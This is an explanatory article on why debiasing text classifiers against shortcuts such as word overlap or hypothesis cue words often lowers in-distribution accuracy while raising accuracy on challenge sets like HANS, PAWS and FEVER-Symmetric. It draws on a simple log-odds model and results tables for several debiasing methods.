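# The trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and counterfactual or out-of-distribution accuracy in debiased text classifiers

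## What a shortcut is and what debiasing tries to change

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or not toxic for an online comment. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. It can reach high accuracy by relying on a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. For instance, a negation word may appear almost always with one label in the training data but equally often with every label in text from elsewhere. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the outputs that aims to make a classifier rely less on shortcuts. It tends to raise accuracy on text where the cue fails, but it often lowers accuracy on text that resembles the training data.

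The usual way to fit a classifier is standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define it as a search for the model weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. With $N$ training texts $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and the usual cross-entropy loss, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

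Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of text $x_i$, and the loss shrinks as that probability approaches one. The loss doesn't depend on how the classifier arrived at that probability, so using a cue that predicts the correct label nine times in ten lowers the average loss whether or not the cue is relevant to the task.

To find out how well a classifier works on new text, developers hold back part of the labelled data as a test set and train on the rest. Accuracy on the test set is called in-distribution accuracy. This test reveals when a classifier has merely memorised its training examples, but not when it relies on shortcuts, because both parts of the data come from the same pool and contain the same cues. To detect shortcuts, researchers need out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data from another source or on data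 in which the link between shortcut and label has changed.

### Natural language inference and one example

Much of the research on shortcuts uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relationship between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," since the dogs may be running for another reason.

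*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for this task. A challenge set is a test set on which a specific shortcut gives wrong answers. One HANS pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, because it was the actor who paid the doctor. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis words gets this pair wrong. The same rule would give the right answer for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor," even though it ignores who paid whom.

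The word-overlap rule is usually right on the training pairs it applies to. In the training part of MNLI, a large NLI dataset, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that the rule gets right and 261 that it gets wrong. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a classifier could learn negation as a second cue for them and still rely on word overlap elsewhere. The exceptions are also too rare to affect accuracy much on an ordinary test set. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so on a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that got every exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

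Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, used standard training on MNLI for BERT-base, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. Over five runs, it averaged 84.3% on MNLI and 61.1% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The HANS score overstates how well the model does when the overlap rule fails, because half the HANS pairs are true entailments, which the rule gets right. In earlier tests by McCoy and colleagues, four models including BERT were nearly perfect on that half and mostly below 10% on the other. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Debiasing methods aim to raise the HANS figure, and Utama and colleagues took up the subject because earlier methods had done so but lowered the MNLI figure.

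BERT is small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still train it in debiasing studies, partly because they know which shortcuts it picks up. Ravuru and Srivastava say they chose BERT and its successor, RoBERTa, for this reason.

### How cues enter crowd-written data

Word overlap is one shortcut in NLI data. Another is in the hypothesis alone and comes from how people wrote the hypotheses. To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset of 570,152 pairs, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed photo captions to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the two dogs in the field as the worked example.

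Workers who write many such sentences fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found several by examining the words that go with each label. To write something true, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" came to signal entailment. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. To write something false, they used negation or said the people in the photo were sleeping. They seem to have copied some of this from the instructions, where the example of a true sentence contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and the neutral example ends in a purpose clause. Length also helps predict the label, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Some cues have no exceptions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations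 in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction.

A simple way to measure how much these habits reveal about the labels is to train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. The classifier can't compare the two sentences, so without cues in the hypotheses it should do no better than chance, which is 33.3% with three balanced labels. Román Jaimes did this on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, and got 61.6%. The same model got 89.4% with both sentences. The result does not depend on the choice of model, since Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) had already got 69.0% on SNLI with an older kind of network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They tested ten datasets, and the largest relative gains over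 always guessing the most common label came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses themselves.

Part of the 61.6% could in principle reflect knowledge of the world, since some sentences are unlikely to be true of any photo. More importantly, a hypothesis-only score shows that the cues are in the data, but not whether a classifier that sees both sentences uses them. Román Jaimes treats accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% as probably due to shortcuts, which goes too far because a classifier may get the same examples right by comparing the two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis multiplies the odds of the associated label by ten, yet their test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa depends on this cue.

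### When a cue counts as a shortcut, and two kinds of counterfactual

A feature can correlate with the label without being a shortcut. The word "wonderful" predicts a positive film review because it expresses praise, which is what the label records. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, use a causal definition in which a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the correct label unchanged. Changing a film's genre does not turn praise into complaint, so genre is spurious even where horror films get worse reviews. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, emphasizes that a shortcut predicts the label in training but stops doing so when conditions shift after deployment. The causal definition is practical because one can test it by editing text.

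A counterfactual example is a minimally edited copy of an example. A label-changing edit, one of two kinds, alters what the label depends on and leaves the rest alone. In one pair from Román Jaimes, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the edited premise puts their trampoline inside. The label changes from entailment to contradiction, so the classifier's answer should change too, even though the hypothesis still contains the tell-tale word "outside".

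A label-preserving edit changes the shortcut but keeps the label, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. Suppose the premise describes a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in a pool." Rewriting the hypothesis as "The pool is empty" removes the negation word but keeps the contradiction. Label-preserving and label-changing edits test for different faults, and passing one kind of test is little evidence of passing the other. A classifier that gives every text the same label would pass every label-preserving test but get one text wrong in each label-changing pair.

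Both kinds depend on the editor getting the label right. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model write label-preserving edits and another check them, and 94 of the 100 accepted edits they audited had kept the correct label. Alavi calls the other kind of accepted edit, which changes the relevant content but keeps the old label, a false accept. Training on false accepts teaches the classifier to ignore the content that should determine the label.

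### The datasets

Six sources of training data, each with its own test of a shortcut, supply most of the figures on the trade-off.

| Original data | Shortcut | Test where the shortcut fails | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | Cue words in the hypothesis | Hard subsets; revised SNLI pairs | Hard subsets: a selection of original pairs. Revisions: label-changing counterfactuals |
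| MNLI | Word overlap | HANS | Shifted: new pairs from templates |
| FEVER | Cue words in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric | Label-changing counterfactuals |
| QQP | Word overlap | PAWS | Shifted: same words, new order |
| IMDb | Genre and other incidental content | Revised reviews | Label-changing counterfactuals |
| CivilComments | Identity words | The original test set, scored in parts | Shifted proportions, no new text |

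**MNLI** was built like SNLI but with more varied premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Papers on debiasing usually count both test sets as in-distribution. For shortcuts that is fair, because the workers' habits carry over from genre to genre. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored nearly as well on the mismatched set (52.3%) as on the matched one (53.9%).

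The hard subset consists of the test pairs that the same classifier got wrong. A strong 2018 model scored 77.0% on the full matched set and 64.1% on its hard subset. The hard subset still contains cues, because removing contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels.

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in **HANS** from templates with a controlled vocabulary. A third test word overlap in general. In another third, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced"). In the last third, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept"). The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.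 A model's prediction of either neutral or contradiction is scored as non-entailment.

**FEVER** is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering them (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). Each claim is labelled by whether other text from Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or gives too little information. During trials most annotators struggled to negate a claim other than by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, still found that 83% of the training claims with "did not" were labelled "refutes", and that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone. To test the world-knowledge objection, they also trained a claim-only network with and without word representations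 learnt from other text. It scored 57.3% with them and 54.1% without, so most of its accuracy came from the claims themselves.

For FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took pairs of claim and evidence and wrote, for each, a second pair stating a contrary fact. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that he is English, to "Tim Roth is an American actor", with evidence that he is American. Combining each claim with the other's evidence yields two more pairs, both refuted. Every claim then occurs once with each label, so the words of a claim alone don't predict its label. The set has 956 pairs, all derived from pairs that an existing system had classified correctly. *ProoFVer* (2021) describes a version with 1,420 pairs, 708 for development and 712 for testing.

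**QQP**, the Quora Question Pairs, contains about 400,000 pairs of real questions, and the task is to decide whether both questions ask the same thing. Few unrelated questions in it share most of their words, so word overlap predicts the answer well. Utama and colleagues could solve almost 80% of the training pairs with overlap features alone. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) makes overlap unreliable by swapping words within a sentence, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Human raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. In the part of PAWS built from Quora questions, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would be right on about 69%. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on this part of PAWS.

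**IMDb** is a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing. Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 of the shorter reviews and paid workers to reverse the sentiment without making unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the wildest, and three stars out of ten became eight. This produced 1,707 revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The team did the same for SNLI, revising premises and hypotheses separately, which gave 1,600 revised test pairs.

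Unlike the other datasets, **CivilComments** has no rewritten or separately built test set. The version in the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark contains 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities, such as "male". Classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups. Scoring each of the sixteen combinations of identity and toxicity label separately on the test set reveals these errors, which the average can hide.

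### Shortcuts and social stereotypes

Two senses of "bias" apply to CivilComments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a large test set of online comments with identity annotations, uses "unintended bias" to mean that a system performs systematically differently for different demographic groups. This sense is about fairness to people. Shortcut debiasing concerns whether a classifier relies on a cue that the task does not justify using. Usually that cue has no social content, as when "outdoors" signals entailment. SNLI's hypotheses do contain stereotypes about gender and race, but removing the word-overlap shortcut would not remove them.

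In toxicity detection, an identity word can act as the shortcut, so weakening the shortcut partly overlaps with treating groups more evenly. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched CivilComments for cues automatically, six of the ten they found contained identity words. The others included interjections and the frequency of second-person pronouns, which an effort aimed only at stereotypes would have had no reason to look for.

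## Why dropping a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original data

A shortcut predicts the label in both the training data and the original test set, so a classifier that stops using it loses information that would have helped on that test set. How far accuracy falls depends on what else in the text the classifier can use. Other effects can lower accuracy further, such as the training signal lost when a method gives less weight to easy examples, but the loss of information would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training.

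### One core feature and one shortcut

Alavi analyses a simplified model in which positive and negative labels are equally common, and each input has a core feature and one or more shortcuts. The core feature, which represents what the task is about, indicates the correct label with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $r_j$. The features are independent given the label, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

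With independent evidence, odds multiply. A feature that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for the label it points to, and a feature that is right 95% of the time gives 19 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule adds up the features, each weighted by its log-odds:

$$s(x) = \lambda(p)\,v_c + \sum_j \lambda(r_j)\,v_j, \qquad \lambda(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

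The value $v_c$ is $+1$ if the core feature points to the positive label and $-1$ if it points to the negative label, and $v_j$ is defined the same way for shortcut $j$. The classifier predicts the positive label when $s(x)$ is above zero. Alavi proves that standard training of a linear classifier with unlimited data produces this rule.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and a single shortcut 95%. Their weights are 2.20 and 2.94, so the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two conflict, which happens on 14% of examples. Only the shortcut is right on 9.5% of all examples, and only the core feature is right on 4.5%. Removing the shortcut therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy by five points, from 95% to 90%. Suppose that in new data the shortcut agrees with the label only 5% of the time. The standard classifier's accuracy drops to 5%, while a classifier that uses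 only the core feature stays at 90%.

If the shortcut is right 80% of the time, its weight is 1.39, too little to outweigh the core, so accuracy is 90% with or without it. The shortcut still affects the classifier's confidence, which is 97% when the two features agree and 69% when they conflict. With the core alone, confidence would always be 90%. In general, removing a single shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy by $\max(0,\, r-p)$. Several weak shortcuts can together outweigh the core. For example, six cues that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.43, which is enough when all six conflict with the core.

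Experiments on text have found accuracy losses of a similar size. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which trains a classifier to rely on features whose relation to the label stays the same across training environments. Over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, invariant risk minimisation was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than standard training in distribution and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut reversed. The paper attributes the loss to discarding features that still predict the label in distribution. That explanation fits the model, although the accuracies alone can't distinguish lost information from other side effects of the method.

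### When the core feature is always right

When $p = 1$, the core feature always predicts the label correctly. Its log-odds are infinite, so no shortcut can add anything, and a classifier could in principle ignore every shortcut without losing accuracy on any data.

Gradient descent, the usual procedure for fitting the weights, may still produce a classifier that uses the shortcut. Some shortcuts, like "nobody is" in SNLI, have no exceptions in the training data. If the core has no exceptions either, each feature alone classifies the training data perfectly. Gradient descent then tends towards the classifier with the widest margin, or distance between the two classes. A classifier that uses both features needs smaller weights to reach a given margin than one that uses only the core. In Alavi's model, the influence of each feature ends up proportional to the square of its magnitude, which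 is how strongly it shows in the input. A shortcut with twice the magnitude of the core therefore has four times the influence, and the classifier gets every example where that shortcut misleads wrong.

Exceptions in the training data weaken this effect. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) derives an upper bound on the shortcut's weight, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the shortcut's agreement with the label falls to 50%. When the correlation is strong, reversing the shortcut can reduce a margin of about one by about two, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This kind of reliance is the best target for debiasing, since removing it need not lower in-distribution accuracy.

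### Removing one shortcut of two

Most datasets contain several shortcuts, and removing one can lower accuracy on examples where another misleads. If the core feature is again right 90% of the time, and two shortcuts are right 95% and 85% of the time, their log-odds weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. Any two of these outweigh the third, so the classifier predicts the label that at least two of the features support.

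In one test cell (a subset of the test data defined by label and shortcut), the first shortcut points to the wrong label, while the core and the second shortcut point to the correct one. The weights for the correct label exceed those against it by $2.20 + 1.73 - 2.94 = 0.99$, so the classifier is correct. If a developer then neutralises the second shortcut, for instance by training on edited texts in which it appears at random, the balance becomes $2.20 - 2.94 = -0.74$. The classifier now gets the whole cell wrong, because the core alone does not outweigh the first shortcut.

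The next table gives the resulting accuracies. A reversed shortcut is right as often as it used to be wrong, so the first drops from 95% to 5% and the second from 85% to 15%.

| Shortcuts removed | In distribution | First reversed | Second reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| Second | 95.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| First | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

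A developer who removes the second shortcut and tests only for that shortcut sees accuracy rise from 87.6% to 95.0%. But on data where the first shortcut reverses, accuracy falls from 77.6% to 5.0%. Removing the first shortcut instead protects against both, because the core outweighs the second shortcut on its own. In-distribution accuracy then falls by 7.4 points, more than with one shortcut, because the two shortcuts together carried more information.

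Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a set of test cells, doesn't reveal this damage. Alavi proves that in the model it never falls as developers neutralise more shortcuts. In the example, the classifier scores zero on the cell where both shortcuts mislead, with or without the second shortcut. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at zero, even though losing that shortcut lowers accuracy in another cell to zero.

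Alavi tested the prediction on images, where one shortcut can be changed on its own. In one experiment, pictures of birds had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy fell in both cases, as the model predicts, but by far less than the model's all-or-nothing change. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both.

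Another of these experiments shows the lost information more directly. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, each right 95% of the time, to small pictures of cats and dogs. A network with standard training reached 99.2% accuracy in distribution, although using the animals alone would have given only about 73%. Neutralising more shortcuts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points even on images whose misleading shortcuts had all been neutralised already, where the simplest version of the theory predicts no change. Most of the drop came when the last shortcut was removed. In the newly misclassified images, the network misread the animal, and a shortcut had been correcting the mistake.

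### What real text does to the model

Text doesn't divide neatly into a core and a shortcut that are independent given the label. He, Zha and Wang (2019) assume this independence to derive a debiasing method in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, but they also point out that superficial cues carry meaning. They locate the fault in the link between the feature and the label rather than in the feature itself. The word "not", for example, is a cue for contradiction in SNLI, but it also determines what a sentence states. A method that removes the word's influence altogether damages the core too, which lowers accuracy on every test set.

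Cues also depend on one another. In MNLI, for instance, negation helps to predict when the word-overlap rule will fail. When cues are dependent, the best rule is no longer a simple sum of their log-odds, and the accuracy lost by dropping one cue depends on which others remain. The value of $p$ depends partly on how well the classifier uses the core and partly on how consistently people labelled the texts, so two classifiers can lose different amounts of accuracy on the same dataset when they drop the same shortcut.

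#### Useful information that invariance excludes

In the stylised model, the discarded information is unreliable, so discarding it improves accuracy when the shortcut reverses. Some debiasing also discards information that would have stayed useful. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a classifier counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute, with all else fixed, would never change its prediction. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will find it helpful. A developer may want the prediction to ignore whether the review is positive. But an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and detail helps readers. An invariant classifier has to ignore the detail that enthusiasm produced, even if that detail predicts helpfulness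 in every product category. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is therefore not always the one with the best worst-case performance under shift. The two are the same under further conditions, mainly that the attribute has no such useful effect on the text.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how a method enforces invariance. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with one of two penalties. The marginal penalty pushes the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution whether or not the shortcut is present. The conditional penalty does this separately for each label. In MNLI, contradictions contain negation words more often than other pairs do. Even a perfect classifier would therefore answer "contradiction" more often for pairs with a negation word, and the marginal penalty would penalize it for being correct. In their experiment, the conditional penalty greatly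 raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and mildly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on standard training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label.

The right penalty depends on how the data arose. The conditional penalty is right for MNLI because workers received a label and wrote text to fit it. Veitch and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty for helpfulness votes, where readers judge a finished text. Neither penalty guarantees invariance for individual texts, and Fawkes (2023) showed in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that satisfying such a statistical condition does not bound how far a classifier is from invariance. A developer can therefore lose in-distribution accuracy and still have a classifier whose prediction changes when someone edits the shortcut.

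#### Which features count as the core

The loss in accuracy also depends on what developers treat as a shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in tasks requiring language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review should not predict sentiment by itself, since it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. On this view, a good dataset would contain "amazing" equally often with each label.

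Gardner and colleagues model how people produce unbalanced data as a process of rejection. A writer starts from balanced data with two labels and, whenever an example pairs a given word with one particular label, discards it with probability $q$. The word then appears with the other label with probability $1/(2-q)$. If $q$ is one half, that is two times in three, and collecting more data in the same way does not change the proportion. They tested the words in SNLI and found that a very large number deviated from balance, including common ones such as "for" and "there". These words are weak cues, but the earlier calculation with six such cues suggests why a classifier may gain from using them together.

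Treating all of these words as shortcuts would lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system whose purpose is to classify film reviews, but they object that high accuracy obtained this way doesn't demonstrate an understanding of language. This objection justifies building balanced test sets, but it is a weaker reason to make a deployed classifier ignore the word.

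*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, which this view treats as the same question. Kaushik and colleagues use the second as their causal test. If reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" wouldn't change the sentiment. Conversely, if half of all positive and half of all negative reviews use a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing", neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts sentiment, but changing either one reverses it.

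Eisenstein concludes that debiasing should target words that predict the label but could change without affecting it, such as "pizza" but not "delicious". Dropping "pizza" lowers accuracy only while the reviewers' tastes stay the same, whereas dropping "delicious" lowers it nearly everywhere. Applying this criterion requires knowledge of the task, because counts of words and labels don't show whether changing a word would change the label. The additive model can't represent the example with negated verbs, because each word has zero log-odds on its own and the two together determine the label.

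### Whether the two accuracies rise together across models

In the worked examples with a strong shortcut, the classifier with the higher in-distribution accuracy does worse when the shortcut reverses. But in comparisons of many different models, higher in-distribution accuracy often goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted their in-distribution accuracy against their accuracy on shifted data. On several datasets the points lay almost on a straight line when both axes used the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. In tests on another dataset, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved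 it along the line.

They explain the pattern with two classes of normally distributed points. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of the points by $\gamma$, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in a space of many dimensions, the two accuracies then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

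where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, raising in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 95% raises accuracy on the shifted data from about 81.5% to 87.5%. This works because a random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. HANS is closer to that case, since its sentence pairs target a known shortcut.

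Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the opposite pattern in images of tissue from different hospitals. They retrained the last layer of existing networks many times, for one to ten passes through the data, and also used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Across the resulting classifiers, accuracy on images from a new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell. The decline was no longer visible when they pooled all the networks and plotted only classifiers with standard training and ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed the decline because they sampled too narrow a range of models. The common practice of choosing models by in-distribution accuracy narrows the range further, because it discards models that gave up some of that accuracy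 for robustness.

Teney and colleagues found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related in another group's figures for three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts, but positively related in that group's figures for question answering, where the shifts were milder. They also cite BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and scored alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS, so in-distribution accuracy was almost useless for predicting which model was more robust.

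In the stylised model, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can rise together or move in opposite directions. If classifiers ignore the shortcut and differ only in how accurately they use the core feature, an improvement from 80% to 90% raises both accuracies by ten points. If they differ in how much they rely on a shortcut that is right more often than the core feature, one accuracy rises as the other falls. Better models can therefore improve on both test sets even though debiasing any one of them lowers its in-distribution accuracy.

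Later work clarifies when the inverse relation appears. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images whose region predicted the label. Despite this shortcut, accuracy in distribution and accuracy under shift rose together when the labels were clean. They moved in opposite directions when the team corrupted labels at random and trained the networks until they fitted every corrupted label. Stopping earlier restored a positive relation, though a weaker one. In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. Clean labels correspond roughly to a core that is always right, so the clean-label result agrees with the log-odds model. The inverse relation under noisy labels involves memorising errors, which that model leaves out.

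The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks show a positive relation because their shifts leave the harmful shortcuts largely intact. MNLI's mismatched test set would have the same weakness as a test for shortcuts, because its genres are new but its cues are familiar. Averaging over a test set can also hide a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search is bound to favour examples that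 fit the pattern, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as a few odd cases.

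## Measuring the trade-off across several test sets

Debiasing can raise accuracy on one kind of text while lowering it on another, so no single test set can measure the trade-off. A full results table covers the original test set, a hard subset of it, counterfactual pairs, a challenge set split into cells, and data from another source.

The in-distribution drop is how much lower a classifier's accuracy on the original test set is after debiasing than after standard training. If accuracy falls from 84.6% to 83.3%, the drop is 1.3 percentage points. The classifier's balance point pairs its in-distribution accuracy with its score on counterfactual or shifted data, and that score depends heavily on which test set is used.

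In experiments by Utama and colleagues, BERT with standard training scored 84.6% on the matched MNLI test set and 76.8% on its hard subset, the pairs misclassified by a model given only the hypothesis. Both sets come from the same workers and genres, so a change of topic or style can't explain the gap. Misleading cues explain only part of it, because a hypothesis-only model also tends to fail on pairs with wrong labels. The selection also doesn't account for word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which can't be measured without the premise.

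Testing on data from another source mostly shows whether debiasing has damaged the classifier in general. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI. With standard training, BERT scored 80.1%. With four debiasing methods, it scored between 79.6% and 80.3%, even though they raised its HANS accuracy from 52.4% to between 56.8% and 65.0%. SNLI's crowdworkers had much the same writing habits as MNLI's, so a classifier gains little on SNLI by dropping a shortcut. A fifth method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong, and it lost 4.7 points on SNLI.

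### Accuracy by cell

Test cells divide a test set by label and shortcut. If $D_g$ is the set of examples in cell $g$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's answer for text $x$, then

$$\text{acc}_g = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{i \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\, \text{acc}_g$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Total accuracy is the average of the cell accuracies, weighted by cell size. HANS has six cells of 5,000 pairs, one for each combination of its three kinds of overlap with its two labels, so its total is a plain average.

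Alavi trained BERT on MNLI with several debiasing methods and scored each on the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS. The table shows averages over three runs. Product of experts gives less weight to training examples that a biased model (a weak classifier that sees only shortcut features) can already solve. PEEL, Alavi's own method, trains on label-preserving edits. The entailment column can be calculated from the total and non-entailment columns because the two halves of HANS are the same size. The last column gives the flip rate, the share of label-preserving edits that change the classifier's answer.

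| Training | MNLI matched | HANS total | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Worst HANS cell | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 59.0% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 69.8% | 81.1% | 58.5% | 38.7% | 11.8% |
| JTT | 79.7% | 58.3% | 82.8% | 33.8% | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| PEEL, 4,000 steps | 84.8% | 57.2% | 98.9% | 15.5% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| PEEL, 12,000 steps | 84.5% | 62.4% | 97.5% | 27.3% | 9.7% | 8.7% |

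JTT barely changed total HANS accuracy, which fell from 59.0% to 58.3%. But it got about 2,070 more non-entailment pairs right and about 2,280 more entailment pairs wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 5.8% to 24.4%, so JTT would look like a success in a study that reported only this figure. MNLI accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

Even the gain on the non-entailment half is weak evidence that JTT taught BERT to tell the two labels apart. Changing a random 15.5% of the standard classifier's "entailment" answers to "non-entailment" would lower accuracy on the entailment half from 98.0% to 82.8%, the same as with JTT, and raise accuracy on the other half from 20.0% to 32.4%. JTT reached 33.8% on that half, hardly better than random switching. For product of experts, the same calculation gives about 34% on the non-entailment half, but the classifier trained with that method scored 58.5%, so most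 of its gain there comes from telling the labels apart better.

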